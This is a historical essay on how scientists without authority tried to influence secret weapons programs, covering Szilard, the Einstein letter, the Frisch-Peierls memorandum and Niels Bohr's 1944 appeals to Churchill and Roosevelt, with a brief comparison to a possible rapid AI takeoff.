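# Outside Scientists' Influence on Fast-Moving Secret Weapons and Technology Programs

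## Insiders, outsiders and how influence can be judged

Governments have built some of their most powerful weapons quickly and in secret, and scientists who did not run those programs have often tried to influence them. Some wanted to get a program started, while others wanted to change how a weapon would be used or to end the work. The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. Scientists later tried to influence work on the hydrogen bomb, missile defense and biological weapons, and in the past few years outside researchers have begun to examine artificial intelligence (AI) from inside the companies that develop it. Can scientists who do not run a secret, hurried program change its course?

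The Manhattan Project combined secrecy with hurry. The US Department of Energy's history of the project calls them its "watchwords" and counts secrecy as an advantage, because it let the managers make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. Hurry also cut debate short. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, gave the Chicago laboratory designing the project's reactors one week to settle on a design, and argued that even a wrong decision was better than none. The managers skipped the pilot plants and froze the plans of whole factories before the research behind them was finished. Anyone who objected after such a freeze had to argue for stopping construction, which was much harder to win than an argument for changing a design still on paper.

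### Access and authority

The words "insider" and "outsider" conflate access and authority, which are separate in practice. Access is permission to know a program's secrets, and authority is the power to decide what the program does. Sorting people by whether they have each gives four positions.

| Position | Access to secrets | Authority over decisions | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Broad | Yes | A president, a minister, the head of the program |
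| Employed scientist | What the job requires | None beyond his or her own technical work | A chemist at a weapons laboratory |
| Cleared adviser | What the advice requires | None | A professor on a secret government panel |
| Scientist with neither | None, apart from leaks and published work | None | A university physicist who reads the newspapers |

Here, an outsider is any scientist without authority over a program's decisions, even one who knows its secrets. A cleared adviser is an outsider whom a government gives legal access to secrets so that he or she can advise. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, and the Chicago scientists who tried in 1945 to prevent an unannounced atomic attack on Japan were outsiders because they lacked this authority, although they had access. They knew about the bomb because they were helping to build it.

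Scientists employed by a program are sometimes told bluntly that their knowledge gives them little authority. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, then told the atomic scientists that their job was to make the bomb, not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the scientists had thought more about the weapon's consequences than the politicians had. He thinks the government should have commissioned written advice from them, while making clear that nobody had to follow it.

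Presidents also overrule advisers who have direct access to them. Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* collects such advisers' recollections. Donald Hornig recalled that President Kennedy's science committee advised against a Moon landing because of the cost, but Kennedy went ahead anyway. Frank Press, who advised President Carter, recalled that Carter once agreed with a technical evaluation but chose another course for political reasons. Press found that reasonable because a president has to weigh more than the technical side. A rejected recommendation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the president ignored the advice.

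Access also has drawbacks. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel (1974) described officials who expected advisers to accept final decisions quietly or "get off the team". An adviser who goes public risks losing both the seat and the information that came with it, and a more agreeable successor may do more harm than the public statement did good. An adviser who stays silent may find officials citing the panel's authority for a policy that the panel opposed. Primack and von Hippel suspected that advisers tend to overestimate their future influence, because they compare the little they are achieving in a current dispute with an influence that has not yet been tested.

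People also move between positions or hold two at once. *Insiders and outsiders* (Wilson, 2014), a history of American nuclear arms control experts, describes how in the late 1960s these experts rallied with residents against missile defense sites and criticized defense policy before Congress while also using their connections in the White House. The table describes a person's position on a given decision, and the same person can occupy every row over a career.

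### Clearance, compartmentalization and channels

A clearance is an official finding that a person is fit to receive secrets, but it does not by itself entitle anyone to see them. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 rules published by the US Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees government secrecy, also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". Under the definition that the standards agency NIST reproduces, this means an official has judged that the person needs the particular information for a government task. The order also allows "special access programs" with tighter limits. If one is extraordinarily sensitive, the agency head can limit the oversight office's access to its director alone.

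Compartmentalization is the rule that each person in a secret program learns only what their task requires. Groves applied it to the entire Manhattan Project and was, according to the Nuclear Museum, the only person who knew all of it. Scientists who were used to exchanging ideas freely rebelled. At the Los Alamos laboratory, where they designed the bomb, the director J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia because hard problems needed them, but this openness extended only to senior scientists within the laboratory. Ord estimates that around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. The Department of Energy notes that many of them found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Working inside the program was therefore a poor indicator of whether a person had a chance to object to its purpose.

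Someone who knows enough to object still needs a channel, meaning a way to get advice to a decision-maker, such as a private meeting, a committee report, a petition or the press. A secret program may have very few. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview (Part 4)*, an interviewer asked Groves how Roosevelt had followed the bomb's progress. Groves said he did not know whether Roosevelt had ever inquired. Bush saw the president from time to time and sometimes talked to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins, but Groves knew of no other communication. A scientist Bush did not want to hear would have had to find another way to reach Roosevelt.

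Outside advisers can be useful to leaders for this reason. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974), another chapter of the book by Primack and von Hippel, argues that information loses content as it moves up a bureaucracy, because every official along the way can delete something and few have anything to add. An adviser with a secure job elsewhere can bypass them all. The chapter's example does not involve a secret program. In 1962 the physicist Richard Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, handed out Rachel Carson's magazine articles on the dangers of pesticides at a monthly committee meeting and pressed for a study. A panel met over eight months, and in May 1963 Kennedy released a report with conclusions he had not been getting from the Department of Agriculture.

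### How secrecy weakens outside advice

Carson could start that process because anyone could see farmers spraying. But few people outside a secret program know that there is a decision to influence. Executive Order 13526 even lets an agency refuse to say whether requested records exist when their existence is itself classified. The government may spend money on a program for years before the public hears of it.

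A scientist who does learn of the program may be unable to cite any evidence. Daniel Ellsberg, the defense analyst who in 1971 gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, argues in *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing* that spoken testimony is rarely enough, because the press and the public give official accounts the benefit of the doubt. Critics therefore need documents, but the government keeps these secret, often when security doesn't require it. *Toward an Open Advisory System* (1974), also by Primack and von Hippel, cites a Defense Department task force which estimated in 1970 that the government could cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent. The same chapter describes a presidential panel on the safety of underground nuclear tests that asked for its report to be published, but the White House kept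 it secret. A House subcommittee complained in 1960 that even a delay in providing papers often amounted to complete obstruction, because Congress had to act before they arrived.

Officials can also dismiss the critic as uninformed, sometimes sincerely. In a memoir passage reprinted in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010), Ellsberg recalled warning Henry Kissinger in 1968, shortly before Kissinger entered the White House, about what very high clearances do to their holders. Ellsberg said that an official listening to an expert without clearances wonders, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" The exercise is so tiring, he said, that officials soon give it up and stop listening. Other dismissals were tactical. The dissertation *Containing science* describes how the US government questioned the loyalty of some scientists who made moral arguments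 against nuclear weapons, and answered technical arguments by promoting equally technical experts on the other side.

Two things can nonetheless help outsiders influence a secret program. First, secrets leak. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) draws on a declassified official history to report that the Manhattan Project, among the most tightly guarded programs in American history, generated more than 1,500 leak investigations. Second, a secret program has few decision-makers, and a scientist who reaches one of them faces little competition from lobbies, voters or rival agencies. Ord was struck by how much the history of the bomb depended on what particular individuals did. Secrecy probably reduces the number of outsiders who have any influence but increases the influence a well-placed one can have.

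### AI takeoff

The question has become pressing again because of a possible AI takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities rise very quickly, usually because AI does much of the research that improves AI. AI systems would write code, plan experiments and interpret results, producing better systems that do the next round of research faster. If experiments still need weeks on scarce computer chips, or people still have to check the results, those steps would limit the speed, though researchers disagree about how much. An adviser has to consider how far the program will move before the advice arrives. If AI research ran at four times its usual speed, an eight-month review like the one on pesticides would span 32 months of ordinary progress. The history of the bomb is an imperfect guide to such a period. Among the differences Ord lists are that AI is not itself a weapon, that companies may lead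 the work instead of governments, and that the world is not on the brink of total war. He would use that history for hints about dangers and strategies, but doesn't expect it to repeat exactly.

### Five questions

Readers can compare episodes as different as a letter to a president and a safety test at a software company by asking the same questions about each.

1. What did the scientists ask for?
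2. What access did they have, to the secrets and to the people who decided?
3. How much time did they have?
4. What did the decision-makers decide?
5. What would probably have happened anyway?

Decisions are often harder to date than they seem. Roosevelt approved the full-scale Manhattan Project on December 28, 1942, but the Department of Energy's history calls that approval inevitable in light of many smaller commitments, and traces them back to tentative steps in late 1939. A scientist who made a case against the bomb just before Roosevelt's approval would perhaps have been a year too late to influence the decision.

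The last question is about counterfactual influence, or how much a person changed what would otherwise have been decided. This influence comes in degrees, since an adviser may bring a decision forward by a year or alter its terms without changing its direction. It is also separate from whether the attempt was wise. A sensible proposal can fail completely, and a scientist can have a great effect and come to regret it. Ord distinguishes judging the scientists *ex ante*, by what they could know when they acted, from judging them *ex post*, by how things turned out.

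### Why influence is hard to prove

In an invented case, a navy is secretly building an uncrewed submarine that can stay at sea for a year. In March an oceanographer with a security clearance writes a report warning that the navy could not reliably call the vessel back, and in June the minister cancels the project. Twenty years later the oceanographer publishes a memoir claiming that the report stopped the weapon. The archives then open and show that the treasury had already refused the next year's money in January. They also show that the minister already wanted to end the project and chose this oceanographer because of earlier articles against such vessels. Two other scientists had warned about two other submarines, but the navy built both, and neither scientist wrote a memoir.

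The oceanographer need not have lied, since the cancellation did follow the report and compartmentalization hid the treasury's letter. Memoirs of secret advice will therefore tend to overstate the adviser's influence, even when the writer is scrupulous. People who write them also usually have a story worth telling. Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger comes from a memoir too. It is good evidence of what an experienced official believed about clearances, but weak evidence of how most officials behave.

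The two silent scientists are an example of a gap in the whole record. Ord gives the same warning about his own list of people who shaped the bomb. It presumably favors those whose actions were easy to observe, and it leans towards people who turned out to have a large effect. It therefore cannot show how much influence a dedicated person could have expected at the outset. That would require knowing about the failures too, and failed secret advice leaves little behind. American rules declassify documents automatically after 25 years but allow exemptions to 50 and in some cases 75, and nobody can demand a declassification review of papers from a committee that the sitting president appointed. Primack and von Hippel could tell the pesticide story in detail because Kennedy had published the report. Most of the same committee's reports dealt with military matters and were still secret when the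 two men wrote.

The hardest trap to see from outside is the minister's choice of adviser. Officials tend to pick scientists who share their politics, so decisions often match the advice for reasons other than persuasion. Primack and von Hippel cite a 1971 study by Anne Cahn of the dispute over missile defense. With very few exceptions, the only presidential advisers who favored deployment were those who also advised the Defense Department, and the only members of Pentagon panels who opposed it were those who also advised the president. The choice of panel members therefore largely determined the panel's advice. Benjamin Wilson, who wrote the history of arms control experts, argues in Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that elite science advisers looked progressive but ended up protecting existing structures. On that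 view, their prominence partly reflects how well their advice suited the people in power.

The oceanographer's report may still have mattered. Ministers sometimes overrule treasuries, and this one may have needed a scientist's signature to overcome the admirals' opposition. In that case the report turned a wish into a decision. Deciding between the two versions requires papers from before March that show what the minister intended, or a witness with no stake in the story. Evidence of influence is stronger when the advice contradicted a leader's known position and the position then changed than when the leader had sought the advice out. Comparisons between countries can occasionally help too. All five major powers attempted an atomic bomb during the Second World War, which Ord calls something of a natural experiment. If one program moved forward after a scientist intervened while another without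 such an intervention stood still, that is some evidence of influence, though it is limited because the countries differed in much else besides their scientists.

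## 1939–1942: Physicists outside government start the atomic bomb programs

The atomic bomb programs began with proposals from physicists who had no authority in any government. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom when a neutron strikes it. If each split also released neutrons, they could split more atoms in a growing chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of such a reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it. He was living in the United States when he heard of fission in January 1939, and he immediately wanted an experiment to see whether it released neutrons and an agreement to keep the answer from Germany.

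### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard had no job at the time. His reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, describe how he borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and got permission to work at Columbia University for three months. On March 3, 1939, he and the physicist Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in one afternoon.

Szilard had already begun arguing about secrecy with Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate at Columbia. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

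In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, the other physicist most likely to look for neutrons released by fission. He proposed that British, French and American physicists confer privately and publish nothing if the neutrons were found. Fermi disagreed but said he would go along with the majority. On March 18 Joliot-Curie's team announced in *Nature* that it had found the neutrons. Szilard still wanted to withhold Columbia's results, reasoning that the French would agree to secrecy once they saw that Columbia could read their work without sharing its own. Fermi thought this was pointless, and the head of Columbia's physics department decided to publish.

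The campaign for secrecy went against scientists' strong habit of openness. According to Physics Today (1976), even those who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries traditionally thought that secrecy would corrupt science as well as slow it. The idea of a chain reaction was also too easy to find for secrecy to contain it. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer independently saw the possibility within about a week of one another. On April 29, the *New York Times* discussed fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting about them the same day.

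Szilard had more success in 1940, when he helped keep two results out of the journals. One was Fermi's measurement showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. The other was a proposal by Louis Turner of Princeton for making what became known as plutonium, a second possible bomb material. Ord thinks withholding the graphite result probably forced Germany to depend on heavy water, an alternative that came from a vulnerable plant in Norway. He concedes that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite figures, which the Germans seem not to have noticed. But the secrecy probably did little to hinder Germany. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, argue that the Germans measured their own, less pure graphite correctly and were right to choose heavy water. They also report that German physicists got the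 clue to plutonium from an American article published in June 1940.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that a reactor of uranium and graphite looked promising. He and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they drove to his summer cabin on Long Island to ask him to warn Belgium. The plan changed when Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs told him to bypass the government departments and offered to hand a letter to the president himself. Szilard drafted a long version and a short one because he did not know how much the president would read, and Einstein signed the long one.

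*Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39* (Einstein, 1939) made a modest request, calling for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". It suggested that private donors and industrial laboratories might help with the research, and closed by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Sachs did not deliver the letter until October 11, a delay that the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* attributes to the outbreak of war.

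Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. Szilard's group went to its first meeting, on October 21, hoping for an official endorsement that would help them raise private money. When the army's representative asked how much they needed, Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all. The officer then lectured them that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied politely that in that case someone should consider cutting the army's budget, and the officer told them they could have the $2,000.

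The money arrived in the spring of 1940. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States had run any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium since the end of June 1939. In February 1940 he tried to get the government to act by submitting a paper on his reactor and letting the White House know, through Einstein and Sachs, that it would be published unless the government took an interest. This led to another meeting, and Briggs at first proposed excluding Szilard and Fermi because the subject was secret. In June Briggs convened a technical group that included both men, and opened the meeting by announcing that the group would dissolve at the end of the day. He feared a congressional inquiry if the government spent half a million dollars on the advice of recent immigrants and the idea then failed.

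Szilard had a grievance, and he exaggerated when he said that American uranium work then stood still for six months. Chemists at Berkeley began their search for plutonium that same summer. But the historian James Hershberg, in a 2017 interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, also said that the committee had very little staff or money for two years and did virtually nothing. He called the story that the letter led to the bomb "mythology", whereas the National Archives' description credits the letter with launching what became the Manhattan Project. Hershberg's account fits the events better, although the letter did get the Columbia group its first graphite.

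### A bomb small enough to build

In early 1940, at the University of Birmingham in England, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out how much uranium an atomic bomb would need. Their argument persuaded governments to pursue a bomb. Both men were refugees from the Nazis, and they had time to think about uranium because Britain kept them, as enemy aliens, out of secret war work.

A chain reaction dies out in a small lump of uranium because too many neutrons escape before they hit another atom. The smallest amount that can sustain the reaction is the critical mass. Ord cites a May 1939 French estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflects neutrons back. Einstein's letter accordingly described a bomb so heavy that it would have to arrive by ship.

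Frisch and Peierls changed two assumptions by considering a bomb that used nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, which come straight from fission. Uranium-235 is the light form that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and splits far more readily than the rest. Other physicists had mostly assumed that a bomb would need slowed neutrons, because uranium-235 captures these more easily. But such a bomb would explode only weakly, because the slow reaction would heat the uranium and drive it apart before much of it had split.

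Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that a bomb using fast neutrons and pure uranium-235 would have a critical mass of about one pound and explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. Separating uranium-235 was so slow and difficult that producing tons of it for a bomb was hopeless, but producing a pound or two was feasible, though expensive.

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the memorandum's estimate of the critical mass far too low but its analysis fundamentally sound. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and even a minimal version of that design would have needed many times the one pound that Frisch and Peierls proposed. Their mistake made the bomb look easier to build than it was, and nobody can know how officials would have responded to the correct figure.

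Frisch and Peierls also argued that Britain should hurry. No shelter could protect a city against such a bomb, so the best defense was to threaten to use one in return. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so Britain would be too late if it waited until it knew Germany had the weapon. They acknowledged that they did not know whether any other scientists had thought of such a bomb, but suggested that the government look into German uranium purchases and find out what Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method, was doing.

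Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at Birmingham, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior scientific adviser to the British government, and the government set up a committee code-named MAUD. The committee's rules barred Frisch and Peierls because they were refugees. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the physicist George Thomson got around this by making them consultants. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible with about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. It estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants later cost more than 40 times as much.

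### Oliphant's trip

The MAUD report went to Briggs, who filed it without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why nobody had answered. Ord writes that Briggs withheld the report for five months, but it was finished in July, only the month before Oliphant's visit. Briggs may have withheld earlier British papers for longer.

Oliphant took the British results to Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, who began to lobby for a larger program. Oliphant also saw James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who was Vannevar Bush's deputy. That autumn, Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton pressed the case with Conant in Chicago. Conant asked whether they would give up all their other work to build the bomb, and they said yes. Bush briefed Roosevelt in October and launched an accelerated research program on December 6, the day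 before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

Szilard later said that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. The Americans may have been close to acting without him. Popp and colleagues note that Compton's review committee was still considering only slow-neutron bombs in May 1941, but that Lawrence raised the fast-neutron bomb in July, before Oliphant arrived. George Kistiakowsky, a fellow Harvard chemist, had also been telling Conant that the idea was sound. Oliphant probably saved months, a significant amount of time during a war.

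### How long was the delay?

Ord says the major American commitment to the bomb began in September 1942, when Groves took charge. The government had spent about $15 million by then, and it spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years. Ord therefore says the program was stuck in a badly run committee for the three years before Groves took over.

Two years is more accurate. According to Hershberg, the Americans got serious in 1941, and Roosevelt approved an all-out effort in June 1942, three months before Groves arrived. The spending supports this. Federal research committees spent about $920,000 on atomic energy between June 1940 and December 1941, and more than $4 million in the next six months. So the program was growing rapidly in the third of Ord's years. The first two weren't entirely wasted either, since scientists on both sides of the Atlantic were working out the basic physics,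 though Popp and colleagues think a well-funded program could have done this much faster.

### Why a memorandum did more than a letter to the president

Roosevelt could not judge the physics himself, so he passed the letter to Briggs, who saw more danger in wasting money than in losing time. The letter gave Briggs little reason to think otherwise, because it did not estimate how much uranium a bomb would need or what it would cost. Frisch and Peierls supplied a uranium estimate that other physicists could check, and the decision to spend money depended on it.

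The response also depended on who made the argument. Szilard was a foreigner whom few people outside physics had heard of. When he asked the Union Carbide company to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, its research director said he could not gamble with the stockholders' money. Even Fermi had little success. After he briefed the navy in 1939, one of its advisers telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. Oliphant was also a foreigner, but he spoke to Americans who could judge the argument and who had standing with Bush. Briggs had already received the same argument on paper, but it had no effect until Oliphant came.

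The comparison is imperfect because much else had changed by late 1941. Bush had a new agency that answered directly to the president, Britain had endorsed the idea, and money soon stopped being a problem after Pearl Harbor.

German physicists had trained in the same tradition as Frisch and Peierls, often under the same teachers, but none of them wrote an equivalent memorandum. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, devoted half a page of a 42-page report on reactors to a nuclear explosive. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of such a memorandum the greatest obstacle to a German bomb, because without its estimate officials had no basis for committing large sums. The comparison is unusually good evidence that Frisch and Peierls's memorandum mattered, although Germany was winning in 1940 and so also had less reason to want a new weapon.

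### Racing a program that did not exist

Fear of a German bomb drove nearly all of this work, but Germany never mounted a full bomb effort. It spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war and 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues conclude that nobody in Germany ever started a bomb program. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, holds that the German scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had, and that whether they "tried" to build a bomb depends on what the word means. Both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

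Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, argues from this that the physicists helped start a race on a mistaken belief. He thinks the United States would not have sprinted for the bomb unless leading scientists had urged it to and then volunteered. Since there turned out to be no German bomb to deter, the main effect of their work, in his view, was to make nuclear weapons arrive earlier, plausibly by a decade, because peacetime governments would have struggled to justify the expense. Belfield wonders whether international control would have been more likely to succeed if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. He offers the case as a warning to AI researchers, who might one day call for a sprint against a rival that is not racing.

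The decade is a guess. The basic physics was public, and the Soviet Union had its own small program from 1943. But Stalin ordered a crash effort only after Hiroshima, so the American bomb did speed up the Soviet one.

Frisch gave the usual reply after the war: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious". German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany had set up a military uranium project in 1939, before either Britain or the United States had made much progress. Ord thinks it was reasonable to race, and Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. The dates support this view, because Hitler's government did not turn away from a bomb until June 1942, and the scientists could not have known in 1940 that it would.

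The Allies' ignorance of the German program became harder to excuse as the war went on. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in open journals during the war, and many of these physicists would have been essential to a bomb project. Peierls surveyed this literature for the British and found it reassuring, and in August 1942 he co-wrote a second report that showed little alarm. Such papers could have been a deliberate deception, as Oppenheimer warned about one of them in 1944. Still, Ord is surprised that the Allies spied so little on the program they were racing. Hershberg says that they did not learn the truth about it until late 1944, and that by then they wanted the bomb anyway.

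Within a single year, Szilard tried both to slow nuclear physics down and to speed it up. Keeping chain-reaction research secret required every capable laboratory to agree, and one refusal in Paris ended the effort, whereas a bomb program needed only one willing government. When Washington let the matter drop, physicists in Birmingham could still persuade London, and the British findings then led Washington to act. The physicists were also offering wartime officials a weapon they could use, while restraint would have meant asking them to give one up. Physicists who lobbied for the hydrogen bomb after the war had the same advantage, but Szilard lacked it in 1945, when he petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without warning.

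## 1943–1944: Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr learned in October 1943 that the United States was already building the factories for its bomb. In 1939 he had identified uranium-235 as the form of uranium that slow neutrons split, but it was so hard to separate that he went home to Copenhagen that year without expecting a bomb any time soon. By September 1943 German-occupied Denmark had become too dangerous for him. He escaped to Sweden in a small boat, and the Royal Air Force flew him to England in the bomb bay of an unarmed Mosquito. He passed out on the way because his oxygen mask did not fit. Oppenheimer told this story in a 1964 lecture at Los Alamos, which Meade (2023) edited for publication in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

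In England the physicist James Chadwick told Bohr about the project. The Quebec Agreement, which Churchill and Roosevelt had signed that August, gave British scientists a share in the American work. It also barred either government from using the bomb against a third country, or telling a third country about it, without the other's consent. Chadwick wanted Bohr's prestige for the British team, and Bohr joined it as a consultant. Like thousands of others, he had access to the project but no authority over it, but he could also talk to a minister, Sir John Anderson. Anderson was Chancellor of the Exchequer and in charge of the British bomb project, and he had studied the chemistry of uranium as a young man. The two soon became friends.

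Bohr reached the United States late in 1943. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's first serious question at Los Alamos was whether the bomb was really big enough. Bohr was already thinking about how such a weapon would change war.

### What Bohr proposed

Bohr wanted Roosevelt or a representative to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb before it was finished and to open talks about controlling it after the war. The Americans would give away no technical details. In a memorandum of March 1945, Bohr suggested that the first talks need only cover what each ally would do if the physics that everyone knew in outline led to something that required exceptional measures. The public would hear nothing until the governments had reached an understanding.

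Bohr argued that the secret could not last, because physicists all over the world had known the principles before the war. The work had also taken less effort than anyone had feared, and he expected the methods to become simpler still, until any large industrial nation could build bombs. An Anglo-American monopoly would therefore be brief. In a memorandum of July 3, 1944, he weighed this temporary advantage against the "perpetual menace to human security" that would follow if the powers did not agree on control in time. Bohr (1950) later published parts of the memorandum in *Bohr Letter to UN*.

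Bohr also expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break up once Germany was beaten. He had close friends among Soviet physicists and knew something of conditions in their country. He thought that if both sides could build the weapon and neither trusted the other, they would enter an arms race. He saw openness as the only protection. Every country would have to share its scientific discoveries and open its major industrial and military plants to international control, since otherwise any of them could prepare in secret. He knew the Soviet government would find this very hard to accept.

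That was why the timing mattered so much to him. While the Allies were still fighting Germany together and nobody had a bomb, an approach to Stalin could seem like friendly advice. Each government could also judge the others' sincerity by the concessions they were ready to make. If the Americans waited until they had the weapon, or until rival preparations were well advanced, the same approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. Bohr put this most clearly in the March 1945 memorandum, months after he had seen both leaders, so it isn't certain that either heard it in that form.

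Bohr's claim about secrecy was sound, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr also thought that offering the Soviets a full part in the science and industry of an open world might change the whole character of their policy. This claim about trust was a hope, because Bohr had no evidence that Stalin wanted such a part.

### The approach to Churchill

Using the British archives, the political scientist Jacques Hymans shows in *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009) that officials coached and steered Bohr throughout his campaign, which historians have often described as a solitary crusade. In January 1944 the British embassy in Washington reported that Bohr was eager to see Roosevelt but would "be guided in all his actions by Lord Halifax", the ambassador. Halifax and his deputy, Ronald Campbell, needed many conversations to find out what Bohr meant. In February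 Halifax told Anderson that Bohr's idea deserved Churchill's urgent attention.

Hymans also suggests that Anderson gave Bohr the idea. He cites a letter of February 16, 1944, in which Bohr told Anderson that he had been thinking about the problem ever since Anderson confided his own concern. This is slight evidence, because Bohr was being courteous to a minister. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, credited Bohr with starting the debate, and Anderson said shortly before he died that he had never been reconciled to the rejection of Bohr's advice. But Hymans is convincing about who took the idea to Churchill.

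Anderson wrote to Churchill on March 21 that without international control, there would very soon be an arms race between the Soviet Union and the English-speaking powers. He wanted to brief the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the chiefs of staff, to have the Foreign Secretary organize a study, and to consider inviting the Russians to help design a system of control. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, supported him. Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin next to the plea to let more people into the secret. He refused the whole proposal, and refused again when Anderson repeated it in April. So few people knew the secret that Clement Attlee knew nothing about the weapon until he became prime minister in July 1945.

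Anderson's group then decided to use Bohr's prestige. Field Marshal Jan Smuts, the South African leader, whom Churchill trusted, wrote on Bohr's behalf, and so did Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society. Dale worried about Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" and told Cherwell that he would make Bohr write a short, clear summary before the meeting. Cherwell decided to accompany Bohr.

In Washington, Bohr met an old acquaintance, the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, a friend of Roosevelt who already knew of the project in general terms. Early in 1944 Frankfurter described Bohr's ideas to the president and came back with encouragement for Bohr to take to London. When Bohr got there in April, the Soviet embassy had a letter for him from the physicist Peter Kapitza, inviting him to work in Russia. Bohr took the letter as a sign that the Russians were interested in nuclear work. He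 sent a friendly reply but did not go.

Bohr met Churchill on May 16 for half an hour. Churchill kept breaking off to talk to Cherwell about other things. According to Oppenheimer, Cherwell had done nothing to prepare the prime minister, and the two bickered while Bohr hardly got to speak. At the end Bohr asked whether he might write to Churchill, who replied that a letter from him would be an honor, "but not about politics". Bohr later said that Churchill had scolded him and Cherwell like schoolboys.

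Bohr's letter of May 22 (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944) kept to that condition too closely. Most of it describes the huge plants, the harmony between British and American colleagues, and the contrast between modern physicists and the alchemists who failed to make gold. He assured Churchill that responsibility lay with the statesmen alone. He mentioned that the weapon was proving easier to make than expected and that this bore on future competition and control, but he left Churchill to work out the consequences. He did not mention the Soviet Union or request anything. He gave his main message only in the last paragraph, where he reported hearing from an unnamed friend of the president that Roosevelt saw both grave dangers and unique opportunities in the project and hoped to find ways of handling them together with Churchill. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

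### The approach to Roosevelt

In June Anderson got Churchill to agree to at least discuss the postwar problem when he next met Roosevelt. Hymans thinks Anderson's group believed Churchill would accept a proper study of the question if the president asked for one. So they let Bohr seek the Washington meeting he had wanted since January. Frankfurter passed the July memorandum to Roosevelt and arranged an appointment for August 26, and Halifax coached Bohr once more.

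Bohr reported to London that Roosevelt had been sympathetic, and Oppenheimer remembered Bohr as enormously encouraged. It is hard to know what Roosevelt agreed to. Oppenheimer called the meeting a long talk but added that Bohr never quoted a word Roosevelt had said. The only surviving record of Roosevelt's side is a note by Vannevar Bush, who wrote a month later that the president had seen Bohr for a short time and listened to him.

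On September 7 Bohr sent Roosevelt another letter, which a Soviet journal later printed as *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA* (1944). He suggested that scientists from different countries, who had known and trusted one another before the war, could help prepare the ground for the statesmen. Oppenheimer said this letter "may have had unhappy consequences" in the version of his lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in December 1964. He did not explain why, but a president worried about leaks could easily have read the letter as an offer to talk to Soviet physicists.

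### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

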